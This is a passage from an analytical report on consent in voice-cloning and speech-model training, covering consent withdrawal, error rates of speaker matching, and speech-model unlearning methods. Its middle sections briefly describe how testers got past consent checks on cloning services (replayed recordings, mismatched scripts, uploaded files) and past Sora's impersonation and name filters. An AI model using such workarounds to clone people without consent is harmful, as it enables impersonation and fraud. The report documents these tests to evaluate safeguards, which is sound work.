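A university cuts the files into 1,800 clips of 15 seconds for dataset A and keeps her ID and the record's address. A company merges A with two other collections to make dataset B. Its filters remove 7 per cent of her clips, leaving 1,674, and it gives her a new ID, 20351, but keeps a table linking it to the old one. In April it finishes training a speech model on B. Somebody then posts part of B online as dataset C, without speaker IDs or any mention of the record.

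Ana withdraws on 1 June. The archive changes her status and notifies the two registered recipients. The university deletes every clip marked 417. The company looks up 20351, deletes the 1,674 clips and adds her to the list of people to exclude from the next model. The April model stays in service because she agreed to that in January. If she had allowed a clone, the record would also have needed a deadline for deleting the clone.

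Nobody can tell the publisher of dataset C, because it never registered. Even if Ana finds it herself, the publisher has no ID to search for and would have to compare her voice with every clip. It could release a corrected version, but people who had already downloaded C would keep the old one. European law helps a little by requiring a company that erases someone's data to inform everyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

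Dataset C is a realistic example. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (2026) audited 39 datasets of artificial speech and found that they drew on overlapping source recordings and often lacked information about the speakers. Publishers can require people to register before downloading a dataset, as *ParsVoice* does. This gives the publisher a list of people to contact, but it can't stop them from reposting the files.

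### Can anyone ask millions of speakers?

*GEPARD*'s training data came from nearly 1.7 million speakers. At ten minutes each, finding and asking them would take about 279,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 155 people. Many would be impossible to find. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate text-to-speech systems, notes that consent for speech collected from the internet is often unclear or hard to verify at scale. On this view, a rule requiring individual consent would prevent companies from building large speech models, or would favour those that had already built them.

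Collective licensing reduces the number of people a developer has to deal with. The commercials contract lets a developer negotiate training with one union, and the Ethovox agreement is one example of how payment could work afterwards. In 2025 the Swedish music rights society STIM began offering AI companies a licence for its members' songs. Some Nordic countries also let organisations like STIM license on behalf of non-members, who can opt out.

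Collective licensing works well for professional performers but poorly for most other people. Callers to a radio phone-in, for example, have no union. A copyright licence also does not count as individual consent under the GDPR. Illinois lets a legally authorised representative sign the release for a voiceprint, but a union would need clear authority to sign for its members.

For voice cloning itself, the most convincing reply to the objection that asking for consent takes too much work is that developers could train on fewer people. Kim and colleagues' model copied the voices of people outside its training data well after training on about 7,000 readers. At ten minutes each, one employee could ask 7,000 people in about eight months.

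It is less convincing for the other things that companies want from these models. Audiobook readers speak one language in a careful, even style, while Fish Audio trained its model on about 80 languages and dialects. Volunteers have contributed speech in many languages to Common Voice, but most of it is short sentences read aloud, and a model also needs examples of conversation, laughter and interruption. A developer could pay people to record those, as xAI apparently did for some of the conversations behind Grok Voice.

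An opt-out is easiest for developers, because they can proceed unless somebody objects. It works tolerably well where a company is already in contact with the speakers, as Meta was with its users in Europe. A video platform can email every uploader about its plans, but the guests, callers and passers-by in the videos won't get the email.

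## Can a system recognise whose voice or face it is handling?

Software can often recognise a voice or face that it has on file, but it also mistakes strangers for people on file, and does so more often as the list grows. Before training, developers could use this matching to screen a dataset for people who have not agreed, including cases like Ana's, where somebody has reposted her clips without her speaker ID. Later, when a customer uploads a reference sample, a cloning service has to identify the voice before it can check for replication consent.

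### Embeddings, lists and thresholds

*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026), a paper on authorised voice cloning, describes the usual procedure. The system first enrols a known person by computing a speaker embedding from a recording of them and storing it. It then computes an embedding from each new recording and measures its similarity to the stored one. If the similarity is above a fixed threshold, the system reports a match. Face matching works the same way, with embeddings computed from pictures.

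A system makes a false match when it reports that two different people are the same person, and a miss when it fails to recognise someone on file. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common.

A similarity threshold applies only to the model that produced the scores. *MUTE* (2026), a study of ways to protect recordings from cloning, uses a model called ECAPA-TDNN and counts any score above 0.25 as the same speaker. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used a different model, WavLM, whose default threshold is 0.86. On WavLM, copies of one audiobook reader's voice scored about 0.7 on average against other readers, so a threshold of 0.25 would count almost any two readers as the same speaker.

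### What a long list does

The risk of a false match depends on the number of comparisons as much as on the error rate. Checking whether a customer is who she says she is takes one comparison, but checking whether a speaker is on a list of 10,000 people who have refused consent takes 10,000, each of which could produce a false match.

With a false match rate of *p* and a list of *N* people, an innocent speaker draws *N* × *p* false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

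1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a dataset of a million speakers, none of whom is on the list of 10,000.

| False match rate | False matches per innocent speaker | Innocent speakers wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | All but about 45 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | About 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001 | About 10 |

A developer could accept the losses in the middle row, but those in the first row would destroy the dataset. Removing 1 per cent of the speakers would barely affect the model, and the people removed would lose little unless the developer was paying them.

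Ana's request is much easier to handle, because the system has to search for only one person. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a search for her among a million speakers would return about 1,000 strangers. An employee who listened to each for a minute could find her in about two working days, provided the system had not missed her.

A voice-cloning service has less room for error than a dataset compiler, because a false match stops a customer from using her own voice. If the service checked each customer against a list of just 300 singers and politicians, at one false match per 1,000 comparisons, it would wrongly stop about a quarter of legitimate customers.

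### Measured error rates

ECAPA-TDNN has an equal error rate of 0.81 per cent on VoxCeleb1, a standard test made from everyday recordings of 1,251 people. At the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common, someone who is not on a list of 10,000 speakers would falsely match about 81 of them. A system with a long list therefore needs a higher threshold, which causes more misses. Background noise, poor phone lines and very short clips generally make voice matching less accurate. Face matching tends to be more accurate than voice matching when the picture is clear, but blur, bad light or a turned head makes it worse.

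Professional voices are harder to tell apart than ordinary ones. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, collected about 63 hours of speech from 1,168 Japanese voice actors and built a list of about 1,100 of them. Kato then cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not on the list and checked how often the system wrongly matched a clone to someone on it. The test compared voices using two models: ECAPA-TDNN, trained on general English speech, and a similar model trained on Japanese voice actors. Kato set each model's threshold at the equal error rate for real recordings, the point where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent.

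| Test | General model | Voice-actor model |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings of people not on the list, matched to someone on it | 48.9% | 17.5% |
| Clones of those people, matched to someone on it | 46.4% to 54.4% | 13.6% to 17.9% |
| Invented voices, matched to someone on it | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| Clones of people on the list, missed | 31.8% to 49.0% | 18.2% to 32.5% |

The ranges cover two cloning systems. Real and cloned recordings produced false matches at similar rates, so the errors come mainly from similarities between the trained voices, not from the cloning.

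With the general model, a real recording of someone off the list matched an average of 3.9 of the roughly 1,100 actors. That is about 3.5 false matches per 1,000 comparisons, worse than the first row of the illustration. If the matches were independent, about 98 per cent of the recordings would have had at least one, but only about half did. False matches therefore cluster on certain voices. For a given error rate, a screening system would remove fewer people than the formula predicts, but it would repeatedly misidentify the same people.

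Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. With the general model and one of the cloning systems, Kato could cut the share of clones attributed to the wrong actor from 19 to 0.3 per cent, but this also cut the share recognised as the right actor from 68 to 14 per cent. The voice-actor model recognised 57 per cent correctly and attributed almost none to the wrong actor. Training the measuring model on the kind of voice it will be used on clearly helps, but a developer with 80 languages in its dataset could not easily do this for all of them.

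Acting makes speakers harder to recognise, because one performer can sound like several people. Kato cites a test by Yamamoto and colleagues of ten female voice actors, each performing five character styles. The equal error rate was 2.6 per cent when both recordings used the same style and 25.1 per cent when the styles differed. If an actor enrolled with her ordinary speaking voice, a system could easily miss her in a video that copies her best-known character.

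The embeddings of clones also differ slightly from those of real speech, which explains many of the misses. In Kato's data, a clone's closest neighbour was another clone of the same person at least 95 per cent of the time. A system could therefore recognise clones better if it enrolled each person with some clones of their own voice, but the person would have to agree to being cloned.

### The filter that changed everyone's voice

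Lertpetchpun and colleagues ran the most direct test of matching inside a cloning system. They put a filter in front of the StyleTTS2 model to block a chosen audiobook reader. The filter compared each reference sample with every recording of the blocked reader. If any similarity score was above 0.86, it replaced the sample with a recording of a randomly chosen permitted speaker, redrawing until the replacement scored below the threshold.

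| System, with one blocked reader | Similarity, permitted speakers | Similarity, blocked reader | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Filter with the default threshold | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Filter told who each speaker was | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

In the last column, 0.5 means no separation between the two groups of copies and 1 means complete separation.

The default filter stopped the model from copying the blocked reader, but it also replaced the samples of most other people. Those customers would have got clear, natural speech in a stranger's voice. Results were almost identical with 15 and with 100 blocked readers. When the researchers gave the filter the true identities, it replaced only the blocked readers' samples, so the failure was in the recognition step and the swapping itself works.

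One reason is that the filter checked each sample against every recording of the blocked reader, and a single score above 0.86 was enough for the sample to be replaced. Another is that WavLM can give different readers very high similarity scores. With 15 blocked readers, the unfiltered model's copies of one reader scored 0.91 on average against the most similar of the other 14, and 0.88 against their own reference samples. Part of that difference probably arises because the researchers compared each copy with the average embedding of the other readers, which tends to raise the score.

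Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested only the default threshold, one speaker-recognition model and one collection of audiobooks. A threshold tuned on those readers, or a model that distinguishes them more accurately, would probably do better. The result is still a fair warning to a company that uses a ready-made speaker recogniser with its default settings.

### Asking the speaker to say yes

A list of people who have refused also protects only those who have joined it. A woman whose neighbour wants to clone her voicemail greeting is unlikely to be on any list. A service can protect her by refusing to clone any voice until its owner agrees.

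The usual method is a short consent statement read aloud. A thorough check has three parts. A speech recogniser confirms that the person read the words the service chose for that occasion. A comparison of embeddings confirms that the voice in the statement matches the voice in the reference sample. A third program looks for signs that the statement is a replayed recording or a clone. The second part compares only two voices, so at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, an impostor who reads the statement in his own voice has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The same rate would produce too many false matches in a search through a long list of voices.

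Many services have done much less. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, in which its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that they succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four only asked users to declare, by ticking a box or something similar, that they had the right to clone the voice. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were already suing Lovo at the time.

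The other two companies required the speaker to say something specific. NBC Miami reports that Resemble AI required a live recording, and that the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript's spoken consent statement worked better, because an impostor would need a recording of the victim saying those exact words. An impostor could make one by cloning the victim's voice on a service that doesn't check for consent, so Descript's protection depends partly on its competitors' checks.

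Speechify later added a script for users to read. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared and addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, reports that Speechify accepted a recording that did not match the script when the students tested it. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file. The students cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the message from a 2024 robocall that told voters to stay away from a primary election. The document argues a case against Speechify, but the tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat.

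These investigations show which checks a determined person can defeat, but they do not measure how often ordinary misuse gets through. They also show that the weak point is often a missing step rather than inaccurate matching. Speechify would have caught the mismatched recording if it had transcribed the audio and compared it with the script, a routine task for a speech recogniser.

Consent statements have limits even when the software works. An actor who reads the statement in her natural voice and submits a sample in character may fail the comparison, so a service for performers needs to accept a statement in each voice. Someone who has lost their voice to illness can't read a statement at all, though they may want a clone made from old recordings more than anyone else does. The statement also has to tell the speaker what she is agreeing to, because people may read whatever they are sent.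 Lehrman and Sage, for example, would probably have read any test script that Lovo's buyers sent them.

### Opting in to a video app

OpenAI applied the same principle to faces in its video app Sora, released in September 2025. Its "cameos" feature let people put themselves and their friends in generated videos. The app scanned the user's face and ran a liveness check, meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera and not a photograph or screen. The user then decided who else could use the likeness. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that people could withdraw access, or remove any video that included their cameo, at any time.

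This gave people more control than a one-off consent statement, because they could see and delete the results, but it depended on the scan recognising the right person. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, told TIME (2025) that it had got past the app's protections against impersonation within 24 hours. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such checks fail, and it is better equipped to defeat them than most users. Even a single success is serious, though, because an impostor who enrols as somebody else can then give his friends permission to use that person's face.

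Sora also had to stop people from generating public figures who had never enrolled. The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The app blocked prompts containing the name "Zelensky", but "Ukrainian war chief" produced a lookalike at least once. NewsGuard tried the phrase again on 15 and 16 October with several accounts and could not repeat the result. Name filters miss descriptions like this, so a service also needs to compare the finished video with the faces of public figures, which again means checking against a long list.

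### Finding copies after they are published

YouTube checks uploaded videos for copies of people who have asked it to do so. It announced the detection tool with the Creative Artists Agency in December 2024, and in May 2026 opened it to all creators aged 18 and over in the countries where it is available (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*).

To enrol, a creator supplies a government identity document and a short selfie video, from which YouTube computes a template of their face. The system scans each new upload once and queues possible matches for the creator to review. It does not search older videos. The creator can ask YouTube to remove a video, file a copyright claim if it reuses their footage, or leave it alone. YouTube allows for parody and satire when it decides on a removal request.

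Since August 2026 a creator has also been able to make a claim that blocks a video. The uploader can dispute it on four grounds: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the video was not made or altered with AI; or the person does not appear in it, as happens with a false match.

Human review suits the error rates because a creator can dismiss a false match in a few seconds. YouTube can therefore use a fairly low threshold and miss fewer real matches. If it blocked matches automatically, each false match would remove someone else's video.

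YouTube acknowledges that the tool sometimes shows creators real footage of themselves and misses some altered videos, which creators can report by hand. It gives no error rates for either mistake. According to YouTube in Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), creators flagged relatively few videos for removal in the first year. That could mean that harmful copies are rare, but it is weak evidence of how many the tool misses, because creators can't flag a video through the tool if it never showed them that video.

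YouTube's likeness detection tool at first matched only faces. In September 2026 YouTube added voice matching to make the face matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December it began rolling out a separate tool that looks for AI-generated singing in the voices of artists who opt in (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). No independent test of either tool has appeared yet. Singers will be hard to tell apart if their voices are as alike as those of voice actors. Searching YouTube also cannot find a cloned voice that someone plays over the phone.

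### People who sound alike

A match cannot show whether one voice is a copy of the other, which was also true of the forensic comparison in David Greene's case against Google. A speech model generated Kato's 60 invented voices from written descriptions, with no reference sample, yet the general measuring model matched one in six to a real actor. The scores for those matches were as strong as those for a typical pair of recordings of the same person.

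The speech model's training data is undisclosed, so some of the invented voices could be partial copies of real actors. Kato thinks coincidence is more likely, partly because the two measuring models never flagged the same invented voice. A system that required both models to agree would have cleared all 60, but it would presumably also have missed more real clones.

This matters to actors who license their voices, because a company might clone one actor with her full consent and find that the clone scores above the threshold for another, who could then present that score in court. Kato concludes that matching can help to find suspicious recordings but should not decide cases on its own. Kato recommends that a system first check whether the speech is synthetic, set a threshold for each person, and pass doubtful cases to a human. The check for synthetic speech is unreliable with cloning methods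 it was not trained on.

Human listeners are not reliable either. Kato cites a study by Hayashi and colleagues of 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, an online performer who appears as an animated character. When the viewers heard the performer's voice paired with another person's, 56 per cent judged the two to be the same speaker, although speaker-recognition software easily told them apart. The finding is preliminary because the study used one performer and one trial of each kind. But several laws depend on whether listeners recognise a voice, and those who know a voice best may be too quick to think they hear it when someone else is speaking.

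### Protecting people by storing their voiceprints

A system can recognise a person only after they have provided a measurement, or template, of their voice or face. For its detection feature, YouTube keeps a creator's selfie video, full legal name and template for up to three years after they last signed in, and deletes this data when the creator turns the feature off. It asks separately for permission to use the templates to improve its detection models, and says it does not use the enrolment data to train generative models without consent.

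A registry of people who do not want to be cloned is a valuable target for theft, because some systems, such as ZONOS3-Mini, need only an embedding to clone a voice. If the registry's embeddings worked with such a system, a leak could let an attacker clone everyone who had asked for protection. The registry could reduce this risk by using embeddings that no known cloning system accepts, and by answering developers' queries without sharing the list. Developers would then have to send the registry embeddings of everyone in their datasets.

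Screening also means measuring the faces and voices of people who never asked for it. YouTube's tool detects every face in a new upload, including children's, compares it with the enrolled templates, and then discards the data. For people who have not enrolled, YouTube's legal basis is legitimate interests, not consent. A developer that screens a speech dataset processes voices in much the same way. In Illinois, it might need a written release from each speaker before it could lawfully check whether that speaker had refused consent to training. Developers could often screen using the speaker embeddings they already compute when they sort their training data.

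### When the user controls the software

All the checks on users described here run on a company's own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as F5-TTS can run it without these checks, and can delete a filter from a program by editing a few lines of code. Lertpetchpun and colleagues make this point about their own filter, including the version that had access to everyone's true identity.

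Screening the training data still has an effect after a model is released, but it does almost nothing to prevent zero-shot voice cloning. A developer that wants to release its model and still stop people from copying a particular speaker has to change the model's parameters.

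## Can a speech model be made to forget a voice?

Researchers have changed trained speech models so that they stop copying the voices of a few chosen people but still copy other voices almost as well as before. The best results all come from one group's work on one model, Voicebox. Teams that tried the same method on other models did much worse, and the only published attempt to block 100 people at once largely failed.

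### What forgetting means for a speech model

A model retrained without a person's recordings can still copy their voice, so Kim and colleagues set a different aim. When a user supplies a sample of a forgotten speaker, the model should speak the text clearly in another voice, which should vary from one attempt to the next. The model should work as before with samples of anyone else.

The voice has to vary because a fixed change is easy to reverse. If the model always raised a forgotten speaker's pitch by the same amount, a user could lower it again and recover the original voice.

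Kim and colleagues first tried two methods used on other kinds of model. One runs training in reverse on the forgotten speakers, so each step makes the model worse at reproducing their speech. The other trains the model to differ from the original as much as possible on the forgotten speakers and as little as possible on everyone else. They compared these with two methods of their own, using the same ten audiobook readers as in their retraining experiment.

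| Method | Speaker similarity, ten forgotten readers | Word error rate, forgotten readers | Speaker similarity, other people | Word error rate, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Training in reverse | 0.402 | 5.0% | 0.437 | 6.1% |
| Maximising the difference | 0.179 | 47.2% | 0.408 | 5.2% |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 2.5% | 0.523 | 2.6% |
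| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 2.4% | 0.631 | 2.5% |

Maximising the difference gave a low similarity score mainly by ruining the speech. A speech recogniser got nearly half the words wrong, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to produce noise. The same parameters seem to handle both the voice and the words, so pushing the model away from a voice also damages its speech.

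### Training with random voices

A better approach is to show the model what to produce instead. That requires examples of the forgotten speaker's sentences in other people's voices, with the same timing, and such recordings don't exist. Teacher-guided unlearning generates the examples with a frozen copy of the original model, called the "teacher". This is possible because Voicebox can speak in a random voice when it isn't given a voice sample.

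Each training example takes four steps:

1. The program takes a clip of a forgotten speaker with its transcript, and hides part of the audio.
2. The teacher generates the same words without hearing the clip. The result, *r*, is in an arbitrary voice.
3. The program mixes *r* with random noise *x*₀, as in ordinary training: *r*ₜ = (1 − *t*)·*x*₀ + *t*·*r*.
4. The model receives the mixture, the text and the part of the forgotten speaker's clip that is still audible, and predicts *r* − *x*₀.

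If *v* is the model's prediction, the loss is the average over the hidden part of

‖(*r* − *x*₀) − *v*‖²

Unlike in ordinary training, the voice in the audible part is unrelated to the voice in *r*, so the model learns to ignore samples of these speakers' voices.

Training also included ordinary examples from other speakers, so that the model could still copy their voices. The total loss was 0.2 times the ordinary loss plus 0.8 times the forgetting loss, though only about one example in five came from a forgotten speaker. The main experiment ran for 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 to train the original model. Most of the forgetting happened in the first tenth of the run. Copies of other people's voices also got worse then, but largely recovered over the rest of the run.

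Sample-guided unlearning is a simpler version that uses real recordings. It joins a clip of the speaker to be forgotten to a clip of someone else and trains the model to produce the second clip. The model forgot speakers almost as well, but it became worse at copying other people's voices, with its score falling from 0.649 to 0.523. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the arrangement of the clips, which leaves audio on only one side of the gap the model has to fill, whereas ordinary training often has audio on both sides.

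The teacher-guided method's score of 0.169 is low enough for the voice to count as a different person's. When Kim and colleagues compared recordings of different people, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.02 to 0.17. The method worked equally well with one, three or ten forgotten speakers. It also worked on a speaker from outside the training data, whose score fell from 0.678 to 0.186, so a developer could use it for someone who first supplied recordings when asking to be forgotten.

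Twenty-five listeners agreed with the scores. On a five-point scale of similarity to the forgotten speakers, they rated the original model's copies 4.44 and the changed model's output 1.28. They rated the quality of the changed model's speech slightly lower than the original's for forgotten speakers, by 0.45 on a scale from −3 to 3, and about the same for everyone else.

Making a model forget one person's voice could also make it worse at copying people who sound like them. Kim and colleagues tested this with clips of other people whose similarity to a forgotten speaker scored above 0.40. The changed model still copied these people well, scoring 0.622 compared with 0.637 before. This is encouraging, but two recordings of the same person average 0.66, so most of these people probably resembled a forgotten speaker only slightly. Voice actors with very similar voices would be a harder test.

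### Measuring whether the new voice is random

Kim and colleagues also devised a randomness score, called spk-ZRF. For each text, it compares the changed model's speech, given a forgotten speaker's sample, with the original model's speech, given no sample. A standard function turns the two speaker embeddings into lists of positive numbers, *P* and *Q*, that each add up to 1. With *M* as the average of the two lists, the difference between the voices is

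½·KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½·KL(*Q*‖*M*)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one such list is from another. The score is 1 minus the average difference over all the test texts, so it would be 1 if the two voices always matched.

On the forgotten speakers, the original model scored 0.846, teacher-guided unlearning scored 0.871, and the method that produced noise scored 0.810. The score penalises noise, but its range is narrow, and it measures closeness to random voices more than it measures variety.

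A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose that voices lie on a line, that random voices fall at −1 or 1 equally often, and that the difference between two voices is the square of the distance between them. A model that chose voices at random would match the comparison voice half the time and be 2 away the other half, for an average difference of 2. A model that always used a voice at 0 would be 1 away every time, for an average difference of 1, and would get the better score.

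A model could therefore score well while giving every forgotten speaker the same average voice. Kim and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of generated speech for eight speakers, and the outputs for forgotten speakers mixed together instead of clustering by person. The plot shows that the output does not depend on the sample. Comparing repeated outputs for the same speaker would test variety more directly.

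### Steering the model while it generates speech

Lee and colleagues propose TruS, a method that alters a speech model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while generating speech) without changing its parameters. They tested it on the open-weight model F5-TTS.

Before anyone asks to be forgotten, the operator runs the model on samples from 30 people and averages the activations at each layer and each step of generation. The average, *P*, represents no particular speaker. When a user supplies a sample of somebody who has opted out, the program takes the activations *X* and computes the direction in which they differ from the average:

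*S* = (*X* − *P*) / ‖*X* − *P*‖

It then removes the part of *X* that lies along that direction:

*X*′ = *X* − 1.2·(*X*·*S*)·*S*

For example, if *X* is (3, 4) and *P* is (3, 0), then *S* is (0, 1) and *X*·*S* is 4. The program subtracts 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 from the second number, leaving (3, −0.8). A factor of 1 would have removed the speaker's distinguishing feature completely, and 1.2 goes slightly further. The program does this only at layers and steps where the speaker's activations differ enough from the average, to avoid damaging the words.

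For ten speakers in the training data, similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 and the word error rate barely changed. For ten speakers outside it, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488 and the word error rate rose from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. TruS requires no training, so an operator could act on a request the same day.

However, 0.477 is not low enough to stop many of the steered copies from passing as the person, by the 0.25 threshold that *MUTE* uses for ECAPA-TDNN, the model Lee and colleagues measured with. It is also the best result from three settings tried on the same ten speakers. It came from averaging over 30 people, while averaging over 10 gave 0.535 and over 50 gave 0.525. Lee and colleagues did not ask listeners to judge the voices.

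Another test used actors' recordings of emotional speech to check whether steering preserves emotion. The emotion in the copies hardly changed, but F5-TTS had copied these voices poorly even before steering (0.217), so there was little of the voice to remove.

TruS has to recognise a speaker before it can steer the model away from them. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect recognition, so the scores for other people are identical to the original model's. In practice, TruS would make the same mistakes as any filter that checks voices against a list, and a customer it wrongly matched would get a distorted version of her own voice.

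### Why did the teacher-guided method do worse on F5-TTS?

Lee and colleagues rebuilt Kim and colleagues' two methods on F5-TTS, starting from the released code.

| Method on F5-TTS | Training time on two A6000 graphics processors | Similarity, ten forgotten speakers | Similarity, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| Further training without the ten | 52 hours | 0.656 | 0.654 |
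| Sample-guided unlearning | 48 hours | 0.106 | 0.290 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 430 hours | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| TruS | none | 0.477 | 0.678, by design |

Sample-guided unlearning removed the ten voices but also made the model bad at copying anyone else. Teacher-guided unlearning left the ten speakers almost as easy to copy as everyone else.

The two studies used different measuring models, so the scores of 0.169 on Voicebox and 0.510 on F5-TTS are not directly comparable. But the teacher-guided method lowered the original score by about three-quarters on Voicebox and by less than a quarter on F5-TTS, a gap too large to come from the measuring models alone.

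The design of the models may be part of the reason. Voicebox receives the exact timing of each speech sound, so the teacher's random-voice speech lines up with the forgotten speaker's clip. F5-TTS receives plain text and works out the timing itself, so the two may not line up. Voicebox was also trained on audiobooks, while F5-TTS was trained on a more varied collection. Lee and colleagues may also have tuned a competing method less carefully than their own.

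Results from a third model, StyleTTS2, also suggest that the method does not transfer easily. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted it to that model, similarity for one blocked speaker fell only from 0.88 to 0.77. The method has worked repeatedly on Voicebox, including on a copy that Kim and colleagues trained on a different set of audiobooks, where the similarity score for ten speakers fell from 0.503 to 0.184. Developers of models with other designs therefore can't assume it will work as well without testing it.

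### What 430 hours means for repeated requests

A 430-hour training run takes about 18 days. If one person a week asked to be forgotten and each request needed a separate run, the runs would take about 22,400 hours a year, enough to occupy three such pairs of processors almost continuously.

The figure depends heavily on the number of training steps. A 2026 study by the group that developed the original method measured 29 hours for 10,000 steps on Voicebox, using two faster processors. At that speed, the original experiment's 145,000 steps would take about 420 hours, so Lee and colleagues probably followed the long version. In the 2026 study, 10,000 steps were enough to make Voicebox forget one speaker, but F5-TTS did poorly even after the long run, so a shorter one is unlikely to help.

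A developer could save time by collecting requests and handling them together, since forgetting ten speakers took no more steps than forgetting one. But that study found a problem with handling requests in separate batches.

### Forgotten voices can come back

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, removed speakers from Voicebox one at a time, as a company would if requests arrived over months. After each removal, they discarded that person's recordings. With the teacher-guided method, the first speaker's score fell from 0.721 to 0.164, then rose to 0.612 when the model was trained to forget the second.

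| Method | First speaker, after request 1 | First speaker, after request 2 | First speaker, after request 3 | Other people, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.649 |
| Sample-guided | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Teacher-guided, with a penalty on large changes | 0.229 | 0.344 | 0.638 | 0.580 |
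| CORTIS, the new method | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

The voice returns because the ordinary training that preserves the model's ability to copy other speakers rewards it for copying any voice it receives. If no examples still teach it to treat the first speaker differently, it goes back to copying them too.

A developer could include everyone who has ever asked to be forgotten in each new run, but would then have to keep the recordings of people who had asked for their data to be erased. The time needed would also grow with each request. On Voicebox, a run for three speakers took 87.5 hours, compared with 29 for one.

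CORTIS avoids keeping the recordings by limiting how each new request can change the model. It first chooses which parameters may change. For each parameter, it measures how strongly the forgetting loss for the new speaker depends on it, and compares that with how strongly the model's other tasks depend on it:

score = *F*(new speaker) / max(*F*(other people), *F*(each earlier forgotten speaker))

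*F* is the Fisher information, roughly the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The program adds a tiny constant to the numerator and denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It then trains only the 30 per cent of parameters with the highest scores, which matter for the new speaker and little else.

CORTIS also restricts the direction of the changes. While forgetting a speaker, it records the main directions in which training moves the parameters. In later requests, it removes any movement along those directions from each update *δ*:

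*δ* ← *δ* − *U*·(*U*ᵀ*δ*)

*U* is a table whose columns are the recorded directions. For example, if forgetting the first speaker moved the parameters east, a later request could move them north or south but not back west. Both restrictions matter. Without the second, the first two speakers' scores rose to 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request.

After five requests, all five speakers the model was asked to forget had similarity scores below 0.2. Each request after the first took about 3.5 hours. The model also became worse at copying other people, whose similarity score fell from 0.649 to 0.527. In 200 pairs of real recordings, two clips of the same person normally scored at least 0.46, and Kim, Kang and colleagues treat anything lower as a failure to copy. If the score for other people kept falling at its average rate since the first request, it would reach 0.46 after about nine requests.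 This is a rough projection because the score has not fallen steadily, but a service with many customers would receive far more than nine requests.

The five voices were also quite different from one another, with similarities between −0.12 and 0.23. Five women who narrate romance novels in a similar style would probably be harder to separate.

CORTIS also keeps some personal information after it deletes the recordings, because it needs each earlier speaker's Fisher values and recorded directions, which come from that person's speech. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject a competing method partly because it stores a changed copy of the model for each person, from which somebody could work out a speaker-specific direction. The same objection applies, perhaps less strongly, to CORTIS. A regulator would have to decide whether the stored values and directions are still the person's data.

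### From one speaker to a hundred

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested up to 100 speakers at once. They changed only the StyleTTS2 module that produces a compact description of a speaker's style. During training, they paired each text with a randomly chosen permitted speaker, whose style was the target. Half the time, they replaced that speaker's sample with one from a blocked speaker but kept the same target, so the model learned to produce a permitted speaker's style when given a blocked speaker's sample.

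Their best version takes the target style directly from real recordings and adds a second loss that pushes the output away from the blocked speakers:

max(0, *d*(output, target) − *d*(output, blocked) + 0.3)

Here *d* is squared distance. If *d* is 0.5 between the output and the target and 0.6 between the output and a blocked speaker, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2. The loss is zero once *d* is at least 0.3 greater for the blocked speaker than for the target.

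| Speakers blocked | Separation | Similarity, blocked | Similarity, permitted | Word error rate, blocked | Word error rate, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 5.3% | 3.7% |

As in the filter tests, 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

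With one blocked speaker, the method separated the two groups well, but the speech it produced from that speaker's sample was harder to understand. An automatic rating of its naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Permitted speakers were hardly affected, so the loss of quality falls mainly on people who try to copy a blocked voice, which many services would accept.

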